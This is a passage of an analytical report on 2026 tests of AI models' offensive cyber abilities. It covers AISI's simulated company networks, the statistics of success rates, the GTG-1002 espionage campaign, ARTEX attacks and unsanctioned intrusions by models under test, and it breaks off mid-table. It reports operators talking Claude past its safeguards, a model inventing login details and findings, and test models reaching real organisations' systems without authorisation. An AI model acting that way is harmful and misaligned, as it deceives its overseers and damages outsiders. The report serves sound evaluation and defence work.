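Even the original scores of zero are compatible with other groups having found many real flaws by then. Booz Allen's models had to find one particular flaw, whereas the people who searched Firefox, curl or the British government's code could count any flaw they found, and they usually had the source code. Booz Allen's models also issued one command at a time, without a scaffold, which is software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. The firm's network test suggests how much a scaffold matters, since Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th overall but rivalled Mythos once it had one.

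The number of attempts may matter even more. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD to find its best-known flaw, while Booz Allen repeated its tests an unstated number of times. Suppose that each of nine models has a probability $p$ of finding a flaw in one attempt and makes $k$ attempts. The chance that all nine fail is

$$P = (1-p)^{9k}.$$

If each model has a 1% chance per attempt and makes five attempts, $P$ is 64%. Nine zeros would be the most likely result, even though any one of these models would almost certainly find the flaw in a thousand attempts. Booz Allen's test therefore shows what a model does alone, in a few attempts, against a chosen target, but it provides little evidence about a team that can make many attempts and will accept any flaw.

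### Who runs the tests and what others can check

| Test | Who is behind it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | University of California, Berkeley, partly with US National Science Foundation money | They can run the tasks themselves |
| ExploitGym | Four academic institutions, with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The method and results, but Anthropic ran Mythos Preview |
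| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd | The code, the targets and the logs of public models |
| Smart contract test | Anthropic and the MATS research programme | The code and the tasks |
| Firefox and Windows patch tests | Anthropic | The description of the method |
| AgentCyberRange | Fudan University | The code, the networks and the tasks |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | The description of the method |
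| Booz Allen's index | Booz Allen | The scores and a general description |

Outsiders could not rerun the most important results, even with the full test, because Mythos Preview was not on general sale. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models and gave the logs to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Reviewing logs is a useful check on the scoring, but it can't show whether a developer had other runs it did not share. ExploitGym has some protection against favouritism because three competing developers took part and its academic members designed the benchmark and the method.

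Both security companies have commercial interests in the subject. Irregular has worked with Anthropic to evaluate a model, and Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* calls the company a "trusted partner" in connection with releases by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These relationships give Irregular early access to models, but also a reason to stay on good terms with their makers. Booz Allen launched its index alongside a product for defending against AI attackers, so it benefits if customers find the results alarming.

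Irregular also has to keep the solutions to its challenges secret, both for security and to avoid contamination. ExploitBench offers a possible compromise. Lee and Brumley published the software that builds a test from a recorded V8 flaw, so other researchers can inspect the method and apply it to flaws from recent months. Those tests would be new to the models until the next generation had trained on them.

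## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

AISI has fewer conflicts of interest than the companies behind many of these tests because it is part of a British government department and sells neither models nor security tools. It often gets new models before release, but depends on developers for that access. During 2026 it switched from testing models on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses to testing them on one that specialists had tried to secure. In April, Mythos Preview got through the first network in three of ten attempts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, got through the second in all twelve attempts.

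### From single puzzles to a 32-step attack

AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, first with chat questions, then with capture-the-flag tasks and later with ranges. It sorts the capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. A person might need up to ten years of experience to complete an expert task, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an article on AISI's first trends report in December 2025. By then, models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. Mythos Preview reached a 73% success rate on expert tasks within about a year of a model first completing one.

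In a later comparison by AISI, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news. The Mythos Preview score is about four points below the 73% AISI first published, perhaps because AISI had changed the tasks or repeated the runs. If one model's score can move that much, a three-point gap between models at this level does not show which is better.

"The Last Ones" tests a whole attack. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. A run can use up to 100 million tokens. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work during the run. AISI estimated, rather than measured, the 20 hours a human expert would need, so the figure is a poor basis for claims about how much faster a model is.

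Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April, and the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The newer model's main advantage was that it sometimes got past the point where both models usually stopped.

The models got further with larger token budgets, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. AISI ran some older models only a few times with the largest budget and never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million tokens, so its results are a reasonably good record of progress at 10 million tokens but are incomplete at 100 million.

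The lack of defenders favoured a model that tries everything, even if its activity would be easy to detect. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. It also warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### What ten runs can show

By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version also solved "Cooling Tower", the seven-step industrial range that the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, though gentic.news had earlier reported two.

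An exact 95% confidence interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of getting at least the observed number of successes, or the chance of getting at most that number, would be below 2.5%. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. For six in ten, it is 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons. The six successes are weak evidence that the later version was better. The result on "Cooling Tower" and the other tests of the version that Anthropic's partners received also suggest an improvement, so it was probably real, but these results don't show that the success rate doubled.

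An attacker who can retry without getting caught would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts, even if the success rate were only 7%, the bottom of the April interval. Finding out whether the danger is growing from month to month would require far more runs.

### A trend that outgrew its test

To measure change over time, AISI estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the two estimates imply growth by factors of

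$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9.$$

The starting date may explain part of the revision. AISI chose late 2024 because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared then. Including the slower earlier years would give a longer doubling time. But the new estimate was close to METR's figure of 4.2 months for software engineering.

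Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks it had. An evaluator finds a model's horizon by looking for the task length at which the model starts to fail. If the longest task in a set takes an expert ten hours, a model that solves every task would get the same scores whether its horizon was 12 hours or 120.

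AISI had kept the tasks hard by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for its ranges. Without the limit, scores would have been too high for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the trend then describes only what they can do with 2.5 million tokens, and the most serious attackers may be willing to pay for more.

In May, AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. More data from the same tasks could not settle this, so AISI needed harder tests. Over the following months, it built several new ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

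### A network with no planted route

The hardest of these, "Zero Energy", simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The designers deliberately left a route to the target in "The Last Ones", but not in "Zero Energy". AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether a model can find and use an attack path on its own.

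The network has three separate domains, for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own accounts and permissions, so controlling one does not give control of the others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists further protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that checks each machine for malicious activity. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, but it has no login details for the network. It must gain administrative control of the research domain and prove this by submitting a secret that belongs to the domain's main administrator account. AISI told the models this objective but gave them no hints.

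This design improves construct validity. A designer who plants a route has already decided that the network can be beaten and has usually chosen familiar weaknesses, so a model that has practised on many such puzzles may do well by recognising the type. Finding a route that nobody knows about is closer to what a real intruder does. If every model had failed, the result would have been ambiguous, as in Irregular's challenges, but two models succeeded.

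The network had no planted route, but it could still contain mistakes. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary for these findings, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target and that AISI's own review missed an error in a router. Expert review evidently cannot guarantee that even a small, purpose-built network is secure.

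AISI tested three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol from July, GPT-6 Astra from September, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from shortly before its mid-November release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
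| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The observation depends on the researchers' judgement, but it fits the design of the test, because a model cannot rely on a familiar attack method when the network's builders did not deliberately plant any familiar weaknesses.

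Many headlines reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network "in five hours". That was the fastest of its twelve runs, at 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. All twelve runs succeeded, so the median is a better guide to cost here than in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, where one cheap success came after about a thousand runs. The twelve runs together probably cost roughly $2,000.

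### How much follows from twelve successes

When every run succeeds, the lower end of the exact interval is easy to calculate. It is the success rate $p$ at which twelve successes in a row would have a chance of only 2.5%:

$$p^{12} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74.$$

GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore fail about a quarter of the time on this network, and twelve runs might not reveal it. The data don't support words such as "always" or "reliably". But the result is much stronger than any of those on "The Last Ones", because even the lowest plausible success rate is far above one half.

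A problem with AISI's computing infrastructure cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the problem was unrelated to the test or the model's skill. A very cautious reader could count the run as a failure, which would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%.

Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol made only five attempts and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all five failures in their 17 combined runs would be Sol's is about one in 6,000. Because both models took the same test, the jump between July's model and September's is the best-supported finding about progress. Irregular saw a similar jump in its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

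Both Astra models scored 100%, so "Zero Energy" was saturated the first time AISI used it. The success rate cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at breaking into networks than its predecessor. Its shorter times and lower costs suggest it is more efficient, but a developer can lower a model's price or run it on faster computers without making it more skilful.

The interval also applies only to the network AISI tested, which had the same protections and the same errors in all twelve runs. Those runs are good evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a thirteenth attempt there. But they cover only one hardened network, so the model might be able to beat nearly all such networks or only a small share of them. Another hundred runs on the same network would narrow the interval without reducing that uncertainty, so a few runs on each of several different networks would be more useful.

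The same limit applies to comparisons with other developers' models, because AISI tested only OpenAI's models on "Zero Energy". Infosecurity Magazine writes that the Astra models proved far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may well be, but Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten on an easier network in May and might also have solved this one. AISI plans to test models from other companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

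### A forecast that failed

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The earlier GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also solved it.

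AISI's forecasters raised their forecasts throughout the year, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*, but progress still exceeded them. When specialists' forecasts are repeatedly too low, it is sensible to expect the next one to be too low as well. A developer or government that plans to strengthen its precautions when AI passes a certain test should prepare well before the forecast date.

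The router error may explain part of the surprise. AISI had predicted results for the network it thought it had built, but tested the models on one that was easier to attack. The error does not explain the progress between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from it too and still failed. It could explain the gap between the forecast and the result if the Astra models would have failed from the intended starting position.

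AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow. That is reasonable, but the results do not give a new doubling time to replace the 4.7-month figure. The ranges "The Last Ones" and "Zero Energy" differ in size, defences and starting conditions, and nobody has placed them on a common scale. AISI could start building one by running the same models, including some older ones, on all its ranges.

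### Which way each condition pushes the result

Much of AISI's technical report covers the test's limitations. Most of these made the simulated network easier to attack than a well-run real one, but a few made the models less effective.

| Condition | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled | Higher than for the public version |
| Router error gave access to internal systems | Higher than from the intended start |
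| No security team watching or responding | Higher than on a monitored network |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Probably higher |
| Security patches from before September 2026 | Higher, if newer patches would have blocked the route |
| Small network without cloud services | Unclear |
| No real users or old systems | Probably lower than on a typical company's network |
| No internet connection | Lower, because models could not look anything up |
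| No human guidance, and room for better tools and budgets | Lower than a skilled team might achieve |

The test was run with safeguards disabled, whereas someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra should encounter refusals and monitoring. The result still matters for people who get around the safeguards. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time its testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours.

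The router error matters more for what the test can show, because it removed a stage that the test was meant to include. The models could reach internal services directly from their starting machine, without first breaking into the externally facing systems, though they still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". Security testers often choose that position deliberately, because intruders do get into networks and defenders need to know what happens next, but here it was an accident.

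For an attack from outside, the chance of success is the product of two chances,

$$P = q \times r,$$

where $q$ is the chance of getting inside and $r$ the chance of reaching the target from there. The twelve successes give an estimate only of $r$. If a model could get inside half the time, its overall success rate would be between 37% and 50%. If it could do so one time in twenty, the overall rate would be about 4% to 5%. Nothing in the results helps to choose between these cases.

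A model that gets through a network with a serious mistake in it has shown that it can exploit such mistakes, but not that it can beat a network whose owners have avoided them. The error arguably made the network more realistic, since real companies also misconfigure their routers, but the result supports a different claim from the one AISI set out to test.

The lack of a security team probably made a large difference too. Endpoint protection was running, so the range was less passive than "The Last Ones", but no person or AI system read the alerts or shut anything down. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, so a round-the-clock team would have had a good deal of time to notice it. How quickly a team would notice depends on its monitoring tools, which had differed widely in AISI's test on its own cloud platform.

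AISI turned off the Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Since stolen login details often let an intruder move through a network, this probably made the task easier, but only a run with the protections on could show by how much. AISI and Irregular used similar words for different levels of protection, and the gaps in AISI's protections may help explain why GPT-6 Astra beat a "hardened" network in AISI's test but, according to Irregular, did not succeed against fully hardened targets in September.

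The network's size could make it easier or harder to attack. A small network is easier to search, but a large one has more out-of-date machines, as well as employees whom an attacker can deceive. Most organisations also rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security, and "Zero Energy" had none. The test therefore cannot show whether a model that is good at attacking this older type of network would be better or worse at attacking a modern one.

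AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is sound as a statement about the models, because they succeeded without help or an internet connection, and a better scaffold could only have made them faster or more versatile. But the 74% is not a floor for attacks on real companies. Although the conditions that made the network easier to beat don't reduce the ability the models showed, that ability may not be enough on networks without those conditions.

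AISI did not measure uplift either. A model that can finish an attack alone would presumably help a novice a great deal, since the novice would have little left to do once inside the network. It is less clear how much the model would help an experienced criminal group, which can already move through networks.

### The NCSC's advice

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

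He did make a more limited claim about real networks. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is compatible with his caution, because a model that could break into one company in twenty would put a great many companies at risk while still being far from able to beat any hardened organisation. The claim is based on the NCSC's experience of how weak ordinary networks are and on AISI's result on a simulated network, which Haigh pointed out may be more secure than many real ones. It is an expert judgement, and no test has measured the share.

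Haigh also expected open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, because open models lag behind the best closed ones by four to six months, according to AISI. Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between January and March 2027. An attacker could then run a comparable model without safeguards, and the lack of safeguards in AISI's tests would no longer be a difference from ordinary use. The estimate assumes that the lag stays the same and that someone publishes the weights of a model that capable.

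Haigh wrote that organisations should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to disconnect any systems that do not need to be on the internet, and to fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days. He said they should take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. He also recommended passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and attack rehearsals.

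Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Like the advice to banks in April, it would be worth following even if the test had overstated the danger. The most demanding part is the requirement to fix flaws within hours, which an organisation can meet only when a patch exists. By November, the maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

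The test also supports some parts of the advice more than others. "Zero Energy" already followed many good practices for preventing an intrusion, but the models got through anyway, and it had no one to detect and stop them. Haigh expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. The results therefore support monitoring and rapid response more strongly than they support additional prevention. This support is indirect because no run included a security team.

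AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical in cyber capability. On 30 November, the day before AISI published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

The next version of "Zero Energy" will correct the router error and isolate the parts of the network more strictly. AISI also plans to start some tests outside the network and others inside it, which would give separate estimates for getting in and for reaching the target afterwards. The announced changes do not include a security team, although AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

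## Real attacks and accidental intrusions as evidence

Nobody was defending AISI's networks while the models attacked them, and nobody meant any harm. Real attackers face victims who may respond, and they often use models whose makers are trying to stop them. In November 2025, Anthropic gave the first detailed public account of an attack run largely by a model.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

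Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen login details and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

The estimate is hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from the speed and volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. It also describes the human contribution of 10–20% as a share of total effort, which is broader than tactical work and presumably includes building the software that directed the model. In both of Anthropic's worked examples, people contributed at most 14% of the combined working time, but they made the decision to attack in those few minutes.

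The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, such claims don't affect the score, which depends only on the recovered string.

### Why researchers doubted the report

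Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. The report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", CyberScoop reported. Others called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

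Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. The recipients could search for the same attackers, but the public still had to trust the company's account. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, shared the concern about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks.

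Beaumont's point about technique does not contradict Anthropic's main claim, which is that the attack was new because a model did work that would otherwise have needed a team of hackers. Anthropic reported that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools and that the group's own software mainly connected them to the model. The complaint about verification is stronger, because only Anthropic could see how much of that work the model did. The company had a commercial interest in its model looking capable, though it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a time.

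### What a real attack can and cannot show

The campaign showed that a well-resourced group wanted to use a commercial model for espionage, and it showed which organisations the group wanted to spy on. It also tested the model with its safeguards on. The operators persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies, and they were detected only after sustained activity. AISI's runs on "Zero Energy" could not have shown this, because OpenAI's safeguards were off and the target was fictional.

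But a real attack usually comes without a record of failed attempts, total cost or human help. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work with other models or by hand would have been invisible to it. The public cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that someone noticed. Suppose that a share $p$ of attacks succeed, and that investigators notice a fraction $a$ of the successes and a fraction $b$ of the failures. The success rate among the known attacks is then

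$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If 5% of attacks succeed, and investigators notice half of the successes but only 5% of the failures, about 34% of the known attacks will have succeeded. Known attacks can also understate the success rate, if skilled intruders stay hidden while clumsy ones set off alarms. Without knowing what fraction of successes and what fraction of failures are noticed, nobody can convert a list of incidents into a model's success rate.

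### Criminal and state use in 2026

By December 2026 the evidence of malicious use no longer came from a single company. Much of it concerns agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect AI models to hacking tools and let the models plan and carry out the stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirmed that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

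The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese developer released in July for authorised security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) adds that the security company CrowdStrike suspected a 26-year-old in China who had used both ARTEX and Claude Code. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, a judgment it based on the tool's origin and on prompts written in Chinese.

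South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. In Taiwan, the digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July that compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026). Tenable sells security products, but it cites the government's confirmation.

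Some reports overstated how many attacks succeeded. In October, attackers used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, a company that makes IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure counts environments where attackers tried to sign in. iAfrica gives separate figures for targets and known victims for that attack and for a campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group.

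| Campaign | Organisations or environments targeted | Known to be compromised |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | about 30 | "a handful" |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | more than 200 | at least 9 (about 4.5%) |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | more than 2,250 | at least 162 (about 7%) |

The percentages are minimums, since investigators may not have found every victim. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breaches in 11 days, which would be roughly 70% of the targets. The large gap suggests that the two outlets counted different things, and the lower figure is safer to use until someone explains the higher one.

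These rates are far below GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on "Zero Energy", but the attackers tried many organisations and kept whatever access they gained. A 7% success rate would be poor for someone trying to break into one particular bank, but it gave these attackers at least 162 victims among ConnectWise's customers.

### Cheap models and old weaknesses

The attackers mostly did not use the most capable models. ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing.

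The weaknesses were mostly ordinary too. CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Britain's NCSC reached the same conclusion, and an FBI official had made a similar point in March, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter*. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that some of the South Korean institutions lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

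Tests of whether the most capable models can find zero-days therefore measure an ability that many of these attackers did not need. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview could not have stopped someone using a DeepSeek model against a target without basic protections. Tests of N-days are closer to what attackers are doing. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a November report in which Google's threat researchers describe attackers using language models to study a patch and work out how to attack computers that have not installed it. Xiao and colleagues had tested the same ability at Anthropic in the spring.

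The FBI also believes that ARTEX lets people with little technical knowledge carry out complex attacks. The attacks alone cannot show how large this uplift is, because nobody knows how many novices tried the tool and failed, or what the successful attackers could have done without it. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet in early November, but some may belong to legitimate testers.

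Amazon's decoy systems gave it a rare view of the agents, recording their activity between 3 October and 5 November. This included a scheme to steal access keys for AI models and use them to pay for more thefts. But Amazon could not verify the successes the agents claimed on systems outside its view, according to IBTimes UK. Caution about those claims is sensible after GTG-1002, which showed that an attacker's log may record successes that never happened.

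Real attacks also provide evidence about defenders, which AISI's ranges could not. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes the frameworks as trading stealth for speed. In the fastest cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, though IBTimes Australia stresses that this was not the average. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system can take an hour. A test with a security team should therefore measure how quickly the team can act as well as whether it notices the intruder.

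### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions in Britain, announced disruption to some of its online services. It later confirmed that a cyber attack was the cause. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

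The attack and the disruption are confirmed, but the use of AI is the government's preliminary view. The government has not named the attackers, the tools or the methods, and IBTimes UK warns against treating Burnham's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Engadget nevertheless called the incident an "AI-powered hack". The DWP had found no evidence that anyone had lost data.

Burnham responded to the attack before the investigation was complete. He ordered an expert-led review of it and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a proposed international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The review and the assessment make sense whether or not the attackers used AI. The attack is weaker support for the committee and the agreement, but Burnham was already arguing more generally that people must keep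 control of AI systems.

American incidents raise the same attribution problem. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) relays a Nextgov report that names ARTEX as the suspected tool in a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The attackers' identity and exact method remain unclear. Greig lists breaches at several other federal departments alongside CISA's warning, but their timing is not evidence that AI was involved. JPMorgan Chase, an early user of Mythos Preview, also suffered an attack in November, but The Blaze notes that nobody has confirmed that AI played a role.

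The FBI's response to the tools has consisted of warnings and advice. On 30 November it launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign that involves all 55 of its field offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). The advice includes deciding in advance who can act in an emergency and how to cut off an intruder's access. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) quotes officials who call Countershift a "whole-of-government effort", but the FBI does not appear to have seized or disabled any of the frameworks. ARTEX's own developer took down the original version on 8 October, but copies still circulate. Countershift builds on an earlier FBI campaign, Operation Winter SHIELD, as MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* explains, so the FBI responded to the attacks by expanding work already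 under way.

### Intrusions by models under test

In 2026, models being tested at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real organisations' systems without authorisation. In July, this happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The developers stopped some of their own work in response. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

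OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to a new one on 20 September. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its next flagship model was delayed only briefly.

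Outsiders could check more about the Hugging Face incident than about GTG-1002. On 26 August, METR and Redwood, another AI safety organisation, published reports alongside OpenAI's. A developer that investigates its own test should have its model's logs and can show them to someone independent, whereas the GTG-1002 operators had no reason to share theirs.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the accidental Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC began investigating before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted the investigation unless officials had learned of the breach privately. It may still have widened the investigation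 or made it more urgent.

The changes to testing have so far been voluntary commitments without the force of law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord, which includes outside audits, followed on 29 September. An auditor who checks a company's procedures may still miss a fault in how it isolates a particular test.

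### Why realistic tests endanger outsiders

A model can do more in a test with internet access, real software, plenty of time and its safeguards disabled. Each condition makes the test more informative about what a determined attacker could achieve, and several also make an accident more likely or more harmful.

It is hard for evaluators to avoid disabling safeguards, since many real attackers use models with few safeguards, and the GTG-1002 operators got around Claude's for a while. But when a model doesn't refuse requests, there is one less safeguard against a mistake in the test's design, which could lead the model to break into someone else's computer.

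More runs make the measurement more precise but also add to the risk. For a model with a true success rate $p$, the width of the usual 95% interval after $n$ runs is roughly

$$w \approx 3.92\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If each run has a probability $q$ of affecting an outsider, the expected number of accidents in $n$ runs is $nq$. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs, so it also quadruples the expected number of accidents. The table uses an invented $q$ of one in a thousand and a success rate of 50%.

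| Runs | Width of the interval | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
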